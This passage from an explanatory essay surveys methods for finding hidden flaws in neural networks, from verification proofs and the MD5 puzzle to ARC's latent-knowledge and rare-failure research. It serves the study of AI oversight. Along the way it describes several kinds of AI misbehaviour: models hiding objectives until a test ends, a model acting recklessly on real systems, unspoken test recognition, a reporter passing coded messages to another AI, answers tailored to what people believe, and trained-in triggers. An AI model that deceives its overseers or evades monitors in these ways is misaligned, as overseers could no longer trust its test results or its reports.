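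Documents that describe a flaw also give the model a concept of that flaw, which a tool can then find in its activations. The model in the auditing game was trained on documents saying that reward models are biased, and the descriptions of its activations sometimes named the invented Oxford study. Nothing comparable would cause the networks that stop a Collatz calculation too early to represent that error. A tool that finds a hidden objective could therefore miss a hidden assumption. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their tool cannot currently reveal the algorithms a model uses.

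Natural flaws can be easier to find than planted ones in one respect, because nobody has trained the model to conceal them. KataGo, for example, loses to the ring attack whenever a competent opponent tries it. But a searcher has to think of trying it, and doesn't know whether there is a flaw to find. The agents in AuditBench knew that each model had a planted behaviour, so they had a reason to keep looking.

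### Models that suspect a test

Recent leading models have shown they can recognise a test, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that this can make them behave differently than they would in ordinary use. A model that suspects a test may not act on the suspicion, but a tester can no longer assume that the results hold outside the test.

A model that treats its situation as a possible test can behave better or worse than it otherwise would, which distorts the results. A model with a hidden objective could behave well until the test is over. In the cybersecurity incidents, Mythos 5 instead acted recklessly while treating real systems as part of a simulation.

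A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken suspicion in Opus 4.6 by translating activations from 50 random tokens in each response into text descriptions. They counted a response as suspicious if any of its 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of responses met this criterion on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

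Since these descriptions can be false, the researchers also checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they pushed the model's activations towards the idea of being tested, and fell when they pushed them away from it. But its exact level means little, since in a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the tool detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it. This is probably because the tool sampled only 50 tokens of a long response.

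Better tools for looking inside models may become more important if models reveal less in writing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This ability would make monitors that read a model's reasoning less effective, and perhaps also some of the methods that did best in AuditBench without looking inside the model.

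Testers can also make their tests harder to recognise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to resemble real requests. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made in the lab. Measured suspicion of being tested fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

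## What theory says about finding failures before they occur

A mathematical proof about a network can cover inputs that nobody has tried, and it holds whether or not the network can detect a test. Proofs could therefore reveal failures before they occur. But they take a great deal of work, and they apply only to the properties that people think to check.

### Proving a stated property

Many networks consist mostly of neurons that compute max(0, x), so each neuron either passes on its input or outputs zero. If someone knew which neurons did which, the rest of the calculation would be linear, and standard methods could quickly check whether any input leads to a forbidden output. But n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

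Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of neural networks whose neurons compute max(0, x) is NP-complete. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, but their program is often much faster than the worst case. It searches for a counterexample while letting neurons temporarily break the max(0, x) rule, then corrects them one at a time. Only when it has to does it consider a neuron's two cases separately, one where the output is zero and one where it equals the input. If the program shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property.

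They applied the program to 45 networks of 300 neurons each from a prototype system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. It proved, for example, that a network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so when the other aircraft is close and on a collision course. Earlier methods could only handle networks about a tenth of this size. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks.

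Someone has to state the property and the range of inputs before the program can check anything. For the earlier neuron, which computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), the property might be that the output reaches 1 only if both inputs are at least 1. A solver would prove this for inputs between 0 and 1, but if the inputs could go up to 2, it would find a counterexample with inputs 2 and 0. A person who assumed that inputs never exceed 1 would get the proof and miss the counterexample. A company that thought to ask whether its network reads American dates correctly could simply test a few American invoices. For many tasks, such as finding pneumonia in an X-ray, nobody can write down the right answer as a formula.

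### Proofs that use an explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether understanding a network reduces the computation needed to prove facts about it. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no layers of neurons, to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. A computer can prove such a network's accuracy by running it on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. That soon becomes impractical for longer lists, since ten numbers allow about 10¹⁸ possibilities.

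The networks find the largest number in a list of four by giving more attention to larger numbers. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number receives by about 3.4, so if the two largest numbers are 20 and 17, the 20 receives about 41 times as much as the 17. The attention head then copies what it attends to. The copying may fail for numbers below about 7, but this matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one list in 7,000.

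This explanation reduces the number of cases to check. Because the head produces a weighted average, Gross and colleagues could show that a network gives the right answer for a list if it gives the right answer for certain simpler lists. These contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For the list 5, 9, 20, 12, it is enough to check lists made of 20, 12 and 5, and lists made of 20, 12 and 9. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume that whatever the approximations leave out causes the largest possible error.

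| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining errors | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks' true accuracy is 99.92% in every row, so the shorter proofs are faster but give weaker guarantees. Small errors mostly cancel out in the real network, but a proof must cover the case where they all add up. For example, a hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but the worst case is 100. When Gross and colleagues approximated several parts of the attention calculation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed nothing. They suspect that such errors often cancel for reasons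 that have no short explanation, and suggest settling for estimates of the typical case.

The guarantees were stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a general way to test explanations, as Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues did for group multiplication. Compact proofs are less useful for finding a false assumption, because a network that failed on every list in which all four numbers were below 29 would still meet a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy.

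### A network that almost always outputs zero

The trading firm Jane Street published a network as a puzzle, with all its weights, and asked people to work out what it does. It takes a short text as input and outputs 0 for almost anything. A university student named Alex noticed that all the weights were whole numbers, so someone must have set them by hand. He also worked out the last two layers, which compare 16 numbers with 16 stored ones. For each pair, they compute

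max(0, v − x − 1) − 2 max(0, v − x) + max(0, v − x + 1),

where v is the computed number and x the stored one. With whole numbers, this is 1 if v = x and 0 otherwise. The network gives a nonzero output only if all 16 match.

Alex then tried to find a matching input by automatic search. He turned the network into a set of equations with about 2 million nodes, simplified it to 75,000, and ran a solver that never finished. A different kind of solver reduced the problem to 20,000 variables but got no further. He concluded that the designers had probably chosen a function that is hard to reverse. The layer sizes repeated in 32 identical blocks, and the number 32 suggested a hash function, which scrambles text into a fixed-length number. He computed several common hashes of sample texts, and one of them, MD5, matched the values inside the network.

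The network therefore computes the MD5 hash of its input and checks whether it equals one stored value. This explanation gives the exact condition for the rare output and an estimate of its probability. An MD5 hash has 128 binary digits, so a random text should match about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries. Ordinary testing could not reveal either, because by the rule of three, a trillion tests without a nonzero output would only show that the rate is probably below three in a trillion.

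But the explanation does not provide a matching input. Alex found one only because the designers had left hints that the answer was two English words. An earlier attempt with the 10,000 most common words failed, but a longer list worked. It can be possible to estimate how often a failure occurs without being able to find an example of it, or the reverse.

Alex also found that the network computes the wrong hash for texts longer than 32 characters, because it does not store their length correctly. Jane Street had not known this, which shows that even people who design every step of a network can build in a false assumption without noticing.

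The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) points out that most cryptographers believe someone could scramble a network so thoroughly that no feasible study of its weights would reveal more than its inputs and outputs do. If they are right, some planted faults would be undetectable.

### What a model knows and what a person would believe

A failure can also escape detection because people cannot recognise it when they see it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study this problem by imagining a vault that guards a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery, using plans too complicated for people to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, works out what a camera in the vault will show if the system carries out a given plan. People judge the predicted videos, and the system looks for plans whose videos they will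 like.

A video may show a safe diamond because the diamond is safe, or because someone has replaced it with a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must account for any tampering, so its activations should contain the information that people need. One could therefore train another part, the reporter, to read the activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would supply the answers for cases simple enough for them to be sure.

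Two very different reporters would perform perfectly in this training. One, the direct translator, reports where the diamond is according to the predictor. The other, the human simulator, reports what a person would conclude from the video.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | An empty stand | No | No |
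| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes |

Training can include only cases like the first two rows, because people do not know the right answer in the third. If people make mistakes in the training cases, the human simulator has an advantage, because it reproduces them. Its hidden assumption is that whatever looks true to a person is true, and answers that people have checked can never contradict it.

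### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues looked for a solution by playing a kind of game. One side proposes a training method, and the other describes a possible situation in which the method would still produce the human simulator.

| Proposal | Why it might work | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| A person plans tampering that would fool other people, then supplies the right answers | The answers go beyond what a viewer would notice | The reporter learns to consider every trick a person could think of, but misses tricks based on facts that no person knows |
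| AI assistants teach people more about the world | People can then judge harder cases | Training may acquire some knowledge far more cheaply than people can, even with help |
| Favour simple reporters | The human simulator has to contain a model of how people think | If the predictor is very large, translating from it may be even more complicated |
| Favour fast reporters | Looking up an answer should take less work than imitating a person's reasoning | That reasoning may be easy to imitate in the training cases |
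| Favour reporters that use only the early steps of the predictor's calculation | The predictor has to work out where the diamond is before it can work out the video | What people will believe may be settled even earlier |

The last counterexample involves a careful thief, who first makes the camera permanently show a diamond and will steal the real one only if nobody can notice. Once the thief controls the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can predict what people will believe would answer that the diamond is safe.

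In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but had a counterexample for each of the main approaches. One approach was to penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly. Suppose a series of thieves cover the camera with a picture of the room, each faster than the one before. When a thief is fast enough to do it between two frames, the human simulator's answer suddenly switches from "no" to "yes", while the direct translator's stays the same. But the predictor might represent the world in something like sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence is a small change with a large effect, so the direct translator's answers would also change abruptly.

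Another approach was to reward answers that help a second AI system with some task, since true information should be more useful than guesses about what people believe. The counterexample is a reporter that uses its answers as a code. When people cannot tell which answer is right, the reporter can choose answers, true or false, that pass information to the second system.

Each of these counterexamples shows that a particular method could fail, not that the problem is insoluble. Christiano and colleagues thought that favouring fast reporters was more promising than the ideas they had considered earlier, because a suitable set of training cases might make honest answers the quickest to produce.

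### Estimating the chance of a rare failure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since concentrated on calculating how likely a model is to fail. It writes this probability as the average value of C(M(x)), where M(x) is the model's output on input x, and C is a detector that returns 1 if the output would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Somebody still has to define C, but a single broad definition could cover many failures that nobody has thought of separately.

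*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared ways to estimate how often a small language model gives a particular rare word as its top prediction. One was importance sampling, which means choosing inputs that make the event more common and then correcting for that choice. Suppose a model fails only when a random six-digit code is 000000, so ordinary sampling finds a failure about once in a million tries. If a tester instead makes each digit 0 half the time, the code appears about once in 64 tries. Each appearance is counted as 64 millionths of a failure, so the estimate is still one in a million on average.

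The other method fitted a probability distribution to the model's activations and extrapolated it to rare values. Importance sampling did better than this method, and both did better than ordinary sampling. But importance sampling depends on finding inputs that lead towards the failure. In a case like the hash puzzle, nothing would guide that search.

Other researchers have applied related methods to text that models generate. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) studies unusual completions by a small model trained on children's stories, such as ones with an extreme readability score. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model would give a harmful answer to a particular question, which is useful for a model that answers billions of questions a day. But each estimate applies to a known input,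 and a false assumption usually causes errors on inputs that nobody has considered.

ARC then turned to mechanistic estimates, which it deduces from a network's weights. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that, in networks with random weights, these estimates sometimes came within 30% of the true probability for events 100 times rarer than sampling could detect with similar computation. For example, the computation needed for a million samples would sometimes be enough to estimate a probability of one in 100 million this closely. ARC also trained one network to imitate another by reducing a mechanistic estimate of the difference between them, but this worked no better than ordinary training.

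The *Mike's-Eye View* post describes how ARC hopes to extend this to powerful trained models.

1. Watch the training process and record each new piece of structure as it appears in the weights.
2. Turn these records into advice for a method that makes mechanistic estimates.
3. Combine the estimate with a description of the inputs the model will receive, to get the probability of a catastrophic failure.
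4. Train the model to reduce this probability.

The estimate must never rely on the assumption that untested cases resemble tested ones. The post gives the example of estimating whether more numbers below 2³⁰ have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 100 numbers and finds that 60 have an even number of prime factors and 40 have an odd number. Extrapolating from this sample gives the even group a lead of 20 percentage points overall. A mechanistic estimate starts from the expectation that the two outcomes are equally common and unrelated from one number to the next, so these results move it by only 20 parts in a billion. By the same rule, good behaviour in tests would be almost no evidence that a model behaves well in situations outside them.

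Only part of this plan exists. ARC has methods for random networks, but says it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice. It has also spent little time on realistic inputs, whose frequencies people have to measure because they cannot deduce them from the weights.

### Right answers for unusual reasons

ARC has another idea, called mechanistic anomaly detection, that would avoid having to translate what a model knows. In ordinary cases, the predicted video shows a diamond because there is a diamond in front of the camera. If researchers had an explanation of how the predictor normally arrives at such a video, they could flag any case where it arrived there another way, even without understanding what had happened instead.

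The method is suited to cases in which a network's internal steps change, so it might catch a problem like the one with "@@" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where attention heads that usually measure from a newline started measuring from something else. It would probably miss a mistake like the invoice reader's, because that network follows the same steps when it is wrong as when it is right.

So far it is only a hope. According to the *Mike's-Eye View* post, nobody has managed to state it as a precise mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside while working on explaining why models succeed.

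### ARC's plans since Christiano's return

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and returned as its executive director in 2026, describes ARC's plan in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first is that every regular behaviour of a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. Physicists and mathematicians have usually found such explanations eventually, for example for why simulated billiard balls gather on one side of a table. The second is that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, which he gives less than even odds.

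Nobody can yet deduce from GPT-5.6's weights how often it will solve a simple type of maths problem, though anyone can measure the rate by running it. Christiano thinks this is why nobody can predict which changes in its inputs would make it fail. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

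Christiano argues for trying anyway because he estimates a 20% to 30% chance that existing safety methods will stop working before AI systems broadly surpass people. In a November interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he puts the chance that any single current approach will keep superintelligence under control at no more than 50%.

### Whether the worst case matters for ordinary networks

NP-completeness describes the hardest networks anyone could construct, so the theorem alone does not show that a trained network is hard to check. Katz and colleagues' program succeeded on real networks partly because it could ignore many of the neurons. Ordinary training is also unlikely to produce anything like the hash puzzle, though a person could insert one on purpose. Training builds up a network through small changes that each reduce the error, and half of a hash check would not reduce it.

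The counterexamples about the diamond assume a simplified picture of how a predictor works. The Alignment Research Center rejects any idea that could conceivably fail, and it acknowledges that this may lead it to overlook solutions that would work on realistic models. It accepts this drawback because a method that works on current models might fail on more capable ones with little warning.

Experiments on real language models are somewhat more encouraging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes could usually still read the right answer from the activations, especially in the middle layers. This fits the hope that something like the direct translator is often easy to learn. But people knew the right answers to these questions, and training did not reward the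 models for hiding them, so the harder case remains untested.

Ordinary training can also produce networks that are hard to analyse. Nobody designed ARC's unexplained 432-weight network to resist analysis, or the networks for which Gross and colleagues' short proofs could guarantee only 70% accuracy.

The worst case matters more when developers train a model against the method they use to inspect it. If they train until a detector stops flagging the model, they may have removed the fault or selected a version of it that the detector misses. This is one reason ARC wants to follow a network throughout training instead of relying on the finished weights.
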